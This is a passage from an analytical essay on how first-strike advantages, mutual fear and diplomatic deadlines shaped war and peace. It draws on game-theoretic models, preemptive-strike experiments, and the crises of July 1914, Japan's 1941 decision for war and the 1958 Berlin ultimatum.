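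A state that expects its rival to wait gets 0.5 by waiting too and only 0.45 by attacking. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to wait, which means that neither would change its choice given what the other is doing. But a state that expects an attack gets 0.4 by attacking as well and only 0.35 by waiting. So it is also an equilibrium for both to attack, although both are then worse off than if both had waited.

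The outcome depends on what each believes about the other. If A thinks B will attack with probability $q$, A gets

$$0.4q + 0.45(1-q)$$

on average by attacking, and

$$0.35q + 0.5(1-q)$$

by waiting. Attacking is better if $q$ is above 0.5. If a first strike wins with probability 0.58 instead, the attacker gets 0.48 and the victim 0.32, and A attacks if $q$ is above 0.2. A buildup that makes surprise only slightly more effective can therefore greatly reduce the suspicion needed for war.

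Governments rarely know exactly how their rival reads the situation. Suppose each receives a slightly different estimate of how effective a first strike would be. A government whose estimate leaves it undecided about attacking can't tell whether its rival's estimate is higher or lower, so it thinks its rival is about as likely to attack as not. Peace then survives only if the threshold is above 0.5. As a result, war becomes the likely outcome once a first strike has more than a 0.55 probability of winning, before the bargaining range disappears at 0.6.

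Thomas Schelling (1960) described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. Suppose that 10% of governments will attack whatever happens, 15% are nervous and will attack if they put the danger of being attacked above 5%, and the other 75% will attack only if they put it above 20%. Each government knows these shares but not which kind of government its rival is. The nervous governments see a danger of 10% and decide to attack, which raises the danger to 25%. That is enough to make the other 75% attack too. If only 5% of governments were nervous, the danger would stop at 15% and most governments would wait.

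### What a known date does to this fear

A government that fears an attack at some unknown time has no special reason to expect it tomorrow. A public deadline gives both governments a reason to expect an attack on the same day, and each knows that the other expects one too. Their beliefs can then cross the threshold together, even though the balance of forces has not changed.

A known date also makes striking early more attractive. Suppose A has announced that it will attack on the thirtieth if talks fail, and B believes this. B can attack on the twenty-ninth without running into a simultaneous attack from A. If a first strike wins with probability 0.58, B gets 0.48 by attacking on the twenty-ninth. If B waits, it gets 0.5 if the talks succeed and 0.32 if they fail. Attacking early is better if the chance that the talks fail is above 0.11, whereas the threshold was 0.2 when B didn't know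 the date.

| First striker's chance of winning | Shares for A that neither side would attack to change | Chance of a rival attack above which a state attacks, date unknown | The same, rival's date known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | never attacks | never attacks |
| 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.65 | none | always attacks | always attacks |

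A can foresee B's early strike, so it may put its defences on alert as the deadline approaches, which would reduce B's advantage of surprise. A may also attack before its own deadline. If B suspects that, the deadline frightens B without giving it a safe period for talks. A government therefore has good reason to keep a military deadline secret.

Fearon doubts that this kind of fear explains many wars. He argues that if both sides prefer peace, they have only a coordination problem and should be able to solve it by talking. He also notes that Powell argued, against Schelling, that rational adversaries would not fall into a spiral of reciprocal fear. But talk may not be enough in this example. When a first strike wins with probability 0.58, a government planning to attack gets 0.48 if its rival waits and 0.4 if the rival attacks too, so it would promise peace as readily as a peaceful government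 would, to keep its rival waiting. Pulling vulnerable forces back from the border would be more convincing, because a government that meant to attack would not want to do it.

Fear of a rival can make a state either more aggressive or more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that aggression on one side encourages it on the other when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a state that expects its rival to be aggressive becomes more cautious to avoid a destructive clash. The same buildup could therefore provoke a rival that thinks it can win by surprise with few losses, but restrain one that expects a ruinous war no matter who starts it.

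### First strikes in the laboratory

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) tested whether people attack out of fear when they have nothing to gain. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a popular account of the study, two players each received 1,500 points if neither pressed a red button. A player who pressed it lost 100 points, but the opponent lost 1,000 and could no longer press. Attacking therefore helped a player only if it prevented an attack by the opponent. A significant proportion of players attacked anyway.

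In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, staying passive is the better choice only if the other player is also likely to stay passive, though Simunovic describes it as clearly better. A player who attacks first finishes with 1,400 points, while one who waits finishes with 1,500 if left alone and 500 if attacked. Attacking is therefore the better choice when the chance of being attacked is above roughly one in ten. If more than a tenth of players attack out of fear, the fear is justified, even though nobody wanted to attack at the start.

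*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) used the same game with 176 participants, assigned to groups that meant little to them. People attacked out of fear rather than spite, and they were no more likely to attack a member of the other group than one of their own.

An attack did more damage in Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014). Two players earned money over many rounds, and in any round one could deactivate the other. The victim lost everything earned so far, earned much less afterwards and could not strike back. Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to distinguish attacks driven by spite from attacks driven by fear of the other player's spite. They found a strong fear of spite but no pure spite, and that mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

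These results show that fear can cause attacks that neither side would have made for gain, but not how often governments would behave this way. A player who pressed the button lost only 100 of 1,500 points, and the attack ended the danger. A government that attacks first must expect thousands of deaths and usually retaliation. It also has weeks to find out what its rival intends, and diplomats and allies to help.

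### Why are preemptive wars so rare?

Many writers consider fear a major cause of war. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) notes that the word "fear" appears 187 times in Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, while "honour" appears 91 times and "interest" or "interests" 75 times. The paper also cites scholars who see fear and misperception as causes of the First World War, the Korean War and the Iraq War.

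Yet in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Governments have gone through many tense crises with their forces ready, so the small count is strong evidence that mutual fear of attack seldom leads to war by itself.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* puts the share much higher, with a best estimate of 29% of 79 major interstate wars since the Napoleonic Wars classed as preemptive or preventive. Depending on the coding rules, the estimate ranges from 19% to 33%. The share rose from 15–18% in 1815–1900 to 30–39% after 1945. These figures don't contradict Reiter because they combine the two kinds of war. A few preemptive wars and about twenty preventive ones would produce the same total.

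Preemptive wars are rare, but first-strike advantages can also contribute to wars that nobody would call preemptive. *Preemptive War*, a teaching page from Game Theory 101, attributes this rarity to the fact that the advantage of striking first seldom outweighs the cost of war. Smaller advantages still narrow the bargaining range. In the page's example, the range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04 when a first strike wins with probability 0.58. If the two sides then misjudge each other's resolve and fight, historians will probably blame the misjudgement, although the sides might have settled if the range had been wider. Fearon takes a similar view of July 1914. He doubts that first-strike advantages made peace impossible, since the same governments had lived at peace with the same weapons, but he thinks the advantages left fewer agreements available and made signals of resolve more dangerous.

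Governments may also avoid preemptive wars because they know the danger. A state that expects its buildup to frighten its rival into attacking may keep its forces back or settle early, and a count of wars leaves out crises that end this way. This argument is hard to test and could explain away almost any low count, so it shouldn't carry much weight without evidence that leaders held back for this reason.

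Reiter's count also leaves out some of the ways a buildup can lead to war. A government may attack in October because its army must go home in November, or fight because backing down in public would now be too damaging, without fearing an attack in either case. His finding is a good reason to doubt stories of two peaceful states panicking into war, but it is little help in judging whether a government will attack because its army's advantage is about to run out.

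## Did deadlines and mobilisation cause the wars of 1914 and 1941?

In July 1914, and again in the autumn of 1941, governments set deadlines, moved their forces while diplomats were still talking, and then went to war. Good archives survive from both periods, so historians can compare what leaders wanted before the deadline with what they did when it arrived.

### Vienna's 48 hours

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb student shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, and in early July Germany promised to back whatever action the empire took. On 7 July Austria-Hungary's ministers discussed what to demand of Serbia. All except the Hungarian prime minister wanted terms so harsh that Serbia would almost certainly refuse them, which would open the way to war.

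The Austro-Hungarian envoy delivered the ultimatum in Belgrade at 6 pm on 23 July. It gave Serbia 48 hours to accept ten demands, one of which would have let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in the murder inquiry in Serbia. Vienna had waited until the French president was leaving Russia after a state visit, so that France and Russia could not easily agree on a response.

On 24 July Russia, Serbia's protector, asked Vienna for more time, and its ministers agreed in principle to mobilise part of the army against Austria-Hungary. Vienna refused the extension on 25 July. That afternoon Serbia ordered its own mobilisation, and a few minutes before 6 pm it accepted most of the demands but not the foreign role in the inquiry. The Austro-Hungarian envoy broke off relations and caught the 6.30 train out of Belgrade.

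Russia began secret preparations for mobilisation on 26 July. The same day, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed a conference of the four powers least involved, but Germany rejected it on the 27th. The Germans had some reason to distrust Grey. *Origins of WWI* (2015) recounts that he had agreed to naval talks with Russia that spring and then denied that any were under way, although German intelligence already knew about them.

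On 28 July Kaiser Wilhelm II read the Serbian reply and concluded it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as a guarantee and stop there. But Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day. Its chief of staff, Conrad von Hötzendorf, had warned that the army could not invade until about 12 August, and the foreign minister had replied that the diplomatic situation would not hold that long.

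The Austro-Hungarian army's timetable left two weeks for talks, and Austria-Hungary declared war partly to stop other governments from using that time to negotiate. Its ministers had wanted war with Serbia since at least 7 July and wrote an ultimatum that they expected Serbia to reject. The ultimatum's 48-hour limit did not cause the war, but it made the war much harder for anyone else to prevent.

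### From a Balkan war to a European one

On 29 July Austro-Hungarian guns shelled Belgrade. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned Russia that further steps towards mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. Tsar Nicholas II had already approved a general mobilisation. That evening, after a friendly telegram from Wilhelm, he cancelled it and ordered a partial one against Austria-Hungary alone.

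The Russian generals thought a partial mobilisation was worse than useless. They had no proper plan for one, and it would tie up the trains and staff they would need if Germany joined the war. On 30 July they and the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the tsar to go back to general mobilisation. The chief of staff said he would then smash his telephone so that nobody could reach him with another change of mind.

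In the early hours of the same day, Bethmann had urged Vienna to accept mediation along the lines of the Kaiser's plan. By then he knew that Russia was mobilising against Austria-Hungary and that Britain would probably not stay out of a war between Germany and France. Vienna had not given a clear answer when news of Russia's general mobilisation reached Berlin around midday on 31 July.

Germany then gave Russia twelve hours to stop all its war measures against Germany and Austria-Hungary. The ambassador delivered the demand around midnight. Germany threatened only to mobilise. When Sazonov asked whether that meant war, the ambassador said it did not, but that they were very close to it. Russia did not comply. Germany ordered mobilisation at 5 pm on 1 August and declared war on Russia about two hours later.

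### Why German mobilisation meant war

The other continental armies could mobilise and then wait behind their borders. On 31 July the tsar promised Wilhelm that his troops would do nothing provocative while talks with Austria-Hungary continued, and the Russian army could have kept that promise for weeks.

The German army had no plan to mobilise and then wait. It expected to fight France and Russia together and meant to beat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russian army was ready. Seven of its eight field armies would therefore go west, even if the quarrel was with Russia. The French had fortified their border, so the main force would go through Belgium, and for that it needed the railways through the Belgian fortress city of Liège. German troops were to seize Liège in the first days of mobilisation, before the rest of the army had assembled, so German mobilisation included invading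 a neutral country.

The plan turned Russian mobilisation into a deadline for Germany. If Russia needed about six weeks to deploy its full strength, each day it mobilised while Germany waited left Germany one day less to defeat France. Like the army that must go home in October, Germany had a temporary advantage, but it would lose that advantage in days.

On 1 August 1914 a mistaken report suggested that Britain might keep France neutral, and Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The general who had headed the army's railway section later argued in a book that the section could have moved most of the western armies east within two weeks. If he was right, the timetable was less rigid than Moltke claimed, though no politician could have known this.

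### Did the timetables decide?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the First World War a "war by timetable" in a 1969 book of that name. In his account, no government had planned a general war, but each had a mobilisation plan meant to deter or win one, and these plans determined what happened once the first army moved.

*The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) offers a broader version of this argument. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger, yet soldiers and politicians across Europe believed that attackers would win quickly. The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove that better guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and if everyone fires ten times a minute, they fire 10,000 more. But the ratio is still two to one,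 and Foch ignored that the attackers are in the open while the defenders are in trenches.

Such beliefs matter because leaders act on the first-strike advantage they think they have. Van Evera argues that the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a state can move, how much moving first shifts the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift would let it take or hold. People who believe that attackers have the advantage think a small head start can win or save a great deal of territory. On 31 July 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, told his government that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists.

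Van Evera's definition of preemption includes mobilising first out of fear that the enemy will mobilise, and he applies it to Russia's mobilisations of 1914. The usual definition requires an attack. His broader one suits 1914 well because a Russian order to mobilise was enough to trigger the German plan.

Jack Snyder (1984), in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive*, traces these plans to armies' preference for offensive doctrines, which brought them prestige and independence and made planning simpler. Civilian leaders did too little to check this preference.

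In *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), Marc Trachtenberg disputes the idea that the war was an accident. He argues that political leaders understood what general mobilisation would lead to, and that the generals did not take the decision from them. Nicholas hesitated on 30 July because he knew he might be sending hundreds of thousands of men to their deaths. In *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914* (1990), Levy asks which outcomes each government preferred. German leaders most wanted a war confined to the Balkans. Failing that, they preferred a continental war to a negotiated peace, so long as Britain stayed out. On this view, they took a risk they found acceptable but misjudged what Britain would do.

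Historians still disagree about what the powers wanted. In *New Light on 1914?* by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), Trachtenberg finds that French and Russian leaders also thought in terms of preventive war, and that Germany was reacting to Russian moves more than its critics admit. Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia mobilised only because they believed, correctly, that Germany was bent on war within days. If so, it hardly matters who mobilised first. Stephen Schuker adds that the Germans had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would attack them. Robert Jervis, who introduces the exchange, still thinks Germany's fear of a rearmed Russia was not unreasonable.

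Russia's concealment of its early preparations can support either side of the debate. Van Evera expects states to hide their preparations when they fear provoking an attack, whereas Trachtenberg takes Russian and French deceit as a sign that the two governments knew the risks they were running. Both authors are probably right. A government can know that mobilising may start a war and still mobilise because it thinks being late would be worse. Leaders chose the risk, but the timetables still mattered because they shaped that choice.

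Trachtenberg makes a better objection about the talks themselves. The continental governments gave very little thought to what a settlement might look like, and Germany showed real interest in one only at the very end. He thinks this was natural, because only the danger of war puts pressure on states to compromise. If he is right, removing the danger would also have removed the reason to settle. But the German plan left almost no time between the danger becoming obvious and the fighting starting. Bethmann began to press Vienna seriously in the early hours of 30 July, and the deadline for Russia expired around midday on 1 August.

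It is therefore much more plausible that mobilisation caused the European war than that it caused the Balkan one. If Germany's plan had allowed its army to wait, the armies might have stood facing one another while diplomats discussed the occupation of Belgrade. Whether the diplomats would have reached an agreement depends on how much German leaders wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger. If they wanted to as much as Copeland argues, they would probably have found another occasion for war, but a week might have been enough to reach a settlement if Bethmann's last-minute appeal to Vienna was sincere.

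### Japan's October deadline

Japan's quarrel with the United States also began long before any deadline. *The Pacific War*, a chapter of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal's judgment, describes how by October 1940 Japanese leaders had settled on a policy of occupying Singapore, British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies while trying to avoid war with the United States. In July 1941 Japan moved troops into southern French Indochina. The United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, froze Japanese assets and cut off the supply.

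This surprised leaders in Tokyo. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a history that former Japanese officers prepared for the US Army, the high command and the government had thought the chance of such a break was no higher than even.

On 6 September, Japan resolved to finish preparing for war by late October, and to decide on war if talks showed no prospect of success by early October. It also listed its terms. According to the University of Virginia Law Library translation, the United States and Britain had to close the Burma Road and end all military and economic aid to China, where Japan had been fighting since 1937. They also had to restore trade with Japan and stop strengthening their forces in the region. In return, Japan would promise not to use Indochina as a base for attacking any neighbour except China, and to leave Indochina after a "just peace" in the Far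 East.

Japanese accounts differ on whether this was already a decision for war. The officers' history maintains that the government expected more from diplomacy. JACAR's chronology, *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, says those at the conference thought war was inevitable. Emperor Hirohito was worried enough to ask about the document. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, recalled that the emperor thought it put war ahead of diplomacy, and that the service chiefs assured him it did not.

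Konoe hoped to meet President Roosevelt soon, but the Americans wanted an agreement on the main issues first. The congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor later established, in its *Review of the diplomatic conversations between the United States and Japan*, that they did not know about the October date. Secretary of State Cordell Hull testified that from the outset he had put the chance of a peaceful settlement at less than one in twenty. Secretary of War Henry Stimson wrote in early October that he approved of "stringing out negotiations" for three months while the United States reinforced the Philippines. He did not want the leaders to meet because he feared a meeting would produce concessions at China's expense.

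So the Americans were trying to delay, while the Japanese had little time left. On 10 October the Japanese foreign minister, Teijiro Toyoda, complained to the American ambassador that he had lost a valuable week trying to get information from his own ambassador in Washington, Kichisaburo Nomura. The negotiation experiments suggest that Japan should have revealed its deadline. Doing so might have saved some time, but it would not have changed Stimson's mind about China, and it would have told the Americans when to expect an attack.

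The high command had asked the government to decide by 15 October. On 12 October Konoe met four ministers at his house outside Tokyo. He wanted to keep negotiating. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, thought the talks could not succeed unless Japan gave way on keeping troops in China, and he refused to give way. The navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, left the choice to Konoe.

The records differ on what Toyoda told them. According to the cabinet secretary's minutes, he said he could not promise that the talks would succeed. According to the army's notes, as summarised by JACAR, he saw room for agreement on the troops. In both versions, Tojo demanded a firm reason to expect success before he would ask the high command to wait. Konoe answered that the September decision called for war only if the talks were hopeless, and that they were not.

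The deadline had shifted the burden of proof to Konoe. Once it arrived, he had to show that diplomacy would work, whereas ministers who wanted war had previously had to explain why it would fail. He could not show this, because success depended on the Americans. Tojo could also remind him that he had agreed to the September decision. Konoe's cabinet resigned on 16 October.

Tojo replaced him, but this did not lead straight to war. The emperor told the new government to reconsider the situation without treating the September decision as binding. Japan's own deadline had passed without disaster, and from 23 to 30 October ministers and commanders went through a long list of questions. They asked whether Japan could fight Britain and the Netherlands without also fighting the United States, whether it could make enough synthetic oil to avoid war, and what would happen if it waited until March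 1942.

### Why war had to start in early December

In late July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan's oil stocks would last about two years without imports, or a year and a half if it went to war. At those rates, waiting six months would use a quarter of the stock and leave enough for about thirteen and a half months of fighting. Japan planned to replace the lost imports by capturing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, but it needed fuel to reach them and to keep fighting while it repaired them.

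On 23 October Nagano told the other leaders that the navy was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. That is about 290,000 tons a month, so moving the deadline from 15 October to 29 November used up roughly 430,000 tons. Japan had enough oil for that delay but not enough to wait indefinitely, and its leaders could not tell whether another month of talks would end the embargo.

The weather further limited when Japan could attack. The winter monsoon would make landings in Malaya and the Philippines increasingly difficult, and north Pacific storms would make it harder to refuel a fleet on its way to Hawaii. The army also wanted to finish most of its operations in the south before spring, when the Soviet army could more easily attack in Manchuria. Ministers could make the oil stocks last longer by using synthetic oil or rationing fuel, but if Japan did not attack by early winter, it might have to wait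 until spring.

Japan also faced a shift in naval power towards the United States. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* records that by mid-September the US Navy had contracted for 2,800 ships since the start of the year. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944. The oil shortage and the American naval build-up each gave Japan a reason to fight soon if it was going to fight at all. A settlement that restored oil supplies would have removed only the first reason.

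### The deadline of November

The last attempt at diplomacy had to fit between these limits. On 1 November the leaders met for about seventeen hours. According to the army's notes, its vice-chief of staff at first wanted talks to end on 13 November, because the final military moves would start then. The new foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, insisted on more time, and the army eventually gave him until 30 November. Tojo asked for 1 December. The vice-chief refused, but agreed that talks could run until midnight on 30 November.

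The Imperial Conference of 5 November approved this arrangement, along with two proposals. Plan A offered a general settlement in which most Japanese troops would leave China within two years of peace, while others would stay in the north and on Hainan for a long period. Plan B was a truce in which neither side would advance further in Southeast Asia or the southern Pacific. Japan would move its troops out of southern Indochina, and the United States would resume trade, supply oil and do nothing to hinder peace between Japan and China.

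Tokyo gave its ambassador, Nomura, an earlier deadline than the one the leaders had agreed. A cable of 5 November, reproduced in the Joint Committee's *Intercepted Diplomatic Messages Sent by the Japanese Government* (1941), told him to have an agreement ready for signature by the 25th. On 13 November Nomura suggested waiting a month or two until the course of the world war became clearer. Togo replied on the 16th that this was out of the question and that, in the Joint Committee translation, "there will be no change" in the deadline.

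Six days later he changed it to 29 November. He would not tell the ambassadors why the date mattered, but warned them that afterwards "things are automatically going to happen", in the translation quoted by the Naval History and Heritage Command. The fleet that was to attack Hawaii sailed on 26 November, Japanese time, with orders to turn back if the talks produced a breakthrough. The date could therefore still move a little after the ships had left.

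Hull replied to Plan B about a day after the fleet sailed. His reply, known as the Hull note, called on Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina and to support no Chinese government except Chiang Kai-shek's. Hull described it as a tentative proposal and set no time limit, but Japanese leaders took it as a final demand and concluded that war was unavoidable. The Imperial Conference formally decided on war on 1 December, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December, Hawaiian time.

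### What American readers made of the date

The United States knew about Tokyo's secret deadline. American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic cipher and circulated the decrypted messages to a few senior officials under the name MAGIC. The US Navy translated the cable setting the 25 November deadline on the day Tokyo sent it.

The Americans could see that Japan was serious, but not where it would attack. The congressional *Review* found nothing in the decoded diplomatic messages that pointed to Pearl Harbor. On 24 November the US Navy warned its commanders that Japan might make a surprise move, possibly against the Philippines or Guam. The next day, according to Stimson's diary, Roosevelt told his advisers that Japan might attack as soon as Monday, 1 December. That was the first working day after the new deadline. A second naval message on 27 November was an explicit "war warning",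 but it listed likely targets in Southeast Asia.

Knowing Japan's deadline gave Roosevelt and Hull reason to doubt that the talks were genuine, and did not make them concede faster. Before Nomura presented Plan A to the president on 10 November, he heard that Roosevelt and Hull had confirmed reports that Japan meant to act and that they regarded the meeting as a formality. Hull had access to the decoded deadline and to Japan's description of Plan B as its final offer, but when Nomura pressed for a quick answer on 22 November, Hull told him there was no reason Japan could not wait a few days.

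The Americans learned from decoded cables when Japan would stop negotiating and that its government was preparing to fight, so any small Japanese concession looked like a way of gaining time. Japan might at least have explained its oil problem if it had announced the deadline publicly, but a deadline discovered in secret cables looked like evidence of bad faith.

To buy time, Hull drafted a three-month truce in late November under which Japan would leave southern Indochina in return for limited trade, including some oil for civilian use. He dropped it on 26 November. China had protested strongly, Britain was unenthusiastic, and that week Stimson reported that a large Japanese convoy was moving south from Shanghai. Historians disagree about which of these reasons mattered most. According to *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, Hull told the Japanese ambassadors on 27 November that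 the American public would not accept sending oil to Japan while Japan was reinforcing Indochina. If the convoy contributed to Hull's decision, Japan's military preparations helped prevent the one American offer that might have moved the deadline.

### Would more time have produced a deal over China?

On 3 October Nomura reported that an understanding with the United States depended on one issue, the withdrawal of Japanese troops from China. Neither government conceded much on it. The ministers who met on 12 October agreed to continue talks only on terms that left the stationing of troops unchanged. Plan A offered a partial withdrawal, but Togo privately told Nomura to suggest 25 years if the Americans asked how long the remaining troops would stay. Stimson thought any concession over China dangerous. An American poll found that the share of the public willing to risk war to check Japan's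 expansion had risen from 57 per cent in July to 70 per cent in September.

Waiting alone would have done little to close that gap. While the embargo continued, each month made Japan weaker and the United States stronger, so the Americans had no reason to lower their demands. If the United States had resumed oil supplies to give diplomats more time, it would have lost its main means of pressure, and Japan could have rebuilt its stocks and attacked later. Both sides faced a commitment problem. Japan could not trust the United States to keep supplying oil after Japan pulled back, and the United States could not trust Japan to stay peaceful once it had the oil.

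A truce had a better chance than a settlement, but Plan B and Hull's draft were further apart than they looked. On 24 November Togo told Nomura that an end to American aid to China was indispensable, but Hull's truce would have let the aid continue. Paul Schroeder (1958), in *The Axis Alliance and Japanese-American Relations, 1941*, argues that the United States could still have had most of what it needed. Japan was ready to halt its southward advance and loosen its tie to Germany, and in his view American leaders wasted this chance by insisting on the liberation of China.

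*The Origins of the Pacific War* (Sagan, 1988) explains Japan's decision as a rational choice between two bad alternatives. Japan's leaders could fight an enemy they might not beat, or give up their position in China and depend on American goodwill. Sagan argues that they debated this at length and that, given what they valued, a gamble on war made sense. The October review supports him, since ministers examined waiting and backing down before they chose to prepare for war.

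The historian Eri Hotta (2013) disagrees in *Japan 1941*. She argues that the war was avoidable and that many leaders doubted they could win it, but none would take responsibility for stopping it. The navy, for example, had serious doubts about fighting the United States, but its minister, Oikawa, left the decision to Konoe at the meeting where stating those doubts plainly might have mattered most. A government can't weigh a war rationally if the people who best know the chances of winning keep quiet. Sagan seems right about the pressure the embargo created, and Hotta seems right that Japan's leaders handled it poorly.

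The strongest argument for more time concerns Germany, which Japanese leaders were counting on to defeat the Soviet Union and tie down Britain. On 5 December, two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Red Army began the counter-offensive that drove the Germans back from Moscow. If Japan had taken Nomura's advice and waited until mid-January, it would have used about 580,000 more tons of naval fuel and lost the best of the weather, but it would also have known that its ally was in trouble. That might have persuaded it not to fight, though it would still have had no deal over China and less oil each month. There was a real chance that waiting would have avoided war, but it was probably well below even, because Japan's leaders had already considered waiting until March and rejected it.

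### Who knew, who could wait

| Deadline | Who knew of it | Could it move? | Cost of waiting for the side that set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary's to Serbia, 25 July 1914 | Serbia and the other powers | Yes; the army needed until about 12 August | Other governments might have imposed a settlement |
| Germany's to Russia, 1 August 1914 | Russia, for twelve hours | Only if Germany could delay its attack on France | Each day left less time to beat France before Russia was ready |
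| Japan's, October 1941 | Japan's leaders | Yes, after Konoe's government fell | About 9,600 tons of naval fuel a day |
| Japan's, November 1941 | Japan's leaders and, through decoded cables, a few Americans | By days; further delay risked the winter weather | Fuel, good weather and a growing American lead |

These cases give little support to the idea that secrecy decides whether a deadline is dangerous. Serbia knew its deadline and accepted most of the terms, but Austria-Hungary wanted a war. The Americans knew about Japan's November deadline but not the October one, and they held much the same position on China in both months.

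How easily a deadline could be moved mattered more. Austria-Hungary and Japan both had room to wait. Austria-Hungary chose not to, while Japan waited about six weeks and faced the same disagreement again. Germany had the least room to wait, and its chancellor had just begun to look for a way out. If a deadline turned any of these disputes into a war that might otherwise have been avoided, it was probably the twelve hours that Germany gave Russia.

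Waiting was also dangerous for different reasons in 1914 and 1941. In 1914 Russia could have relieved Germany's fear by halting its mobilisation, and Germany could have relieved Russia's by restraining Austria-Hungary, without either giving up territory or a vital resource. In 1941 the United States could have stopped Japan's oil reserves from shrinking only by supplying more oil, which was what the two sides were bargaining over. A few more days might have helped in 1914, but avoiding war in 1941 would have required Japan to change either its policy in China or its view of who was winning in Europe.

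## Why did other crises with deadlines end differently?

The wars of 1914 and 1941 followed deadlines, but so did some peaceful outcomes. In 1958 the Soviet Union gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin, then let the date pass. In 1962 it agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba the day after the United States asked for an answer. In 1994 Haiti's military rulers agreed to give up power while American paratroopers were flying towards the country. But Iraq stayed in Kuwait past the deadline of 15 January 1991, and a US-led coalition drove it out.

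The political scientist Alexander George studied such attempts, which he called coercive diplomacy. The term means using threats or limited force to make an opponent stop or undo something without first defeating it in war.

### Berlin: the deadline that lapsed

In 1958 West Berlin was an enclave inside communist East Germany, and the roughly 11,000 American, British and French troops there faced a far larger Soviet army. On 27 November the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the three powers leave and that West Berlin become a demilitarised "free city". The Soviet Foreign Ministry's *The Berlin Ultimatum* (1958) allowed the three powers' military traffic to continue unchanged for half a year. If they had not agreed by then, the Soviet Union would give East Germany, which they did not recognise, control of the routes into West Berlin.

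Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty when the six months ended, not to attack. The Western powers would then have to choose between dealing with East German officials and forcing their way through. He needed no special buildup for this, and the army he already had in East Germany could stay there indefinitely. According to the minutes published in Selvage's *Khrushchev's November 1958 Berlin Ultimatum*, he told Poland's leader that there would be no war because Soviet missiles could now hit the United States.

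The Soviets soon softened the deadline. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1959) records that in January 1959 the Soviet deputy premier, Anastas Mikoyan, described it to the American secretary of state as "a six-month period for negotiating". Time's *The Nation Toward the Summit* reported that by March Khrushchev was telling journalists the date had never been firm. The four powers' foreign ministers met in Geneva on 11 May, with both German states as observers, and were still talking when the deadline passed on 27 May.

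Khrushchev could accept this because his threat had already gained him something. The historian Hope Harrison translated the Soviet minutes of his June talks with the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, in the same bulletin as Selvage's article. In them Khrushchev called the threatened treaty a "Damocles' sword" to hold over the West, and Mikoyan pointed out that the Western powers had previously refused to discuss Berlin at all. Khrushchev also counted East Germany's presence at Geneva as recognition in practice.

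He also thought that time was on his side. He expected East German living standards to start overtaking West Germany's in 1961, so he told Ulbricht that their position was to gain time. Eisenhower and his secretary of state believed that time favoured the West, according to Time's *Foreign Relations After the Visit*. As long as both sides expected to be stronger later, neither had a reason to force a decision, unlike the German generals in 1914 and the Japanese admirals in 1941, who expected to grow weaker.

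In June the Soviet Union was still proposing new time limits, first of a year and then of eighteen months, and the Western powers called a recess. When Khrushchev visited the United States in September, Eisenhower refused to discuss anything else until Khrushchev removed the threat. Eisenhower told the West German chancellor, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany* (1959), that they had agreed to resume talks with no time limit but not to prolong them indefinitely. Khrushchev would not put this in writing, but he confirmed it publicly in Moscow.

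The agreement settled nothing about Berlin. A summit in May 1960 collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, and East Germany's economy did not catch up. About 30,000 East Germans left through West Berlin in July 1961 alone. Waiting now hurt the Soviet side, and in June 1961 Khrushchev gave the new president, John F. Kennedy, another six months. By the end of that month NATO's secretary general had announced consultations on emergency military measures, according to the CIA's *Berlin Crisis Chronology* (1961). In July Kennedy asked Congress for more troops and money.

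On 13 August East Germany closed the border and began to build the Berlin Wall. The wall kept East Germans in without affecting the Western powers' rights in the city, and Khrushchev dropped his deadline for good in October. Letting the first deadline lapse had only postponed the dispute, but it gave his side time to find a solution that harmed East Germans but did not require the West to retreat.

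### Cuba: a day to answer

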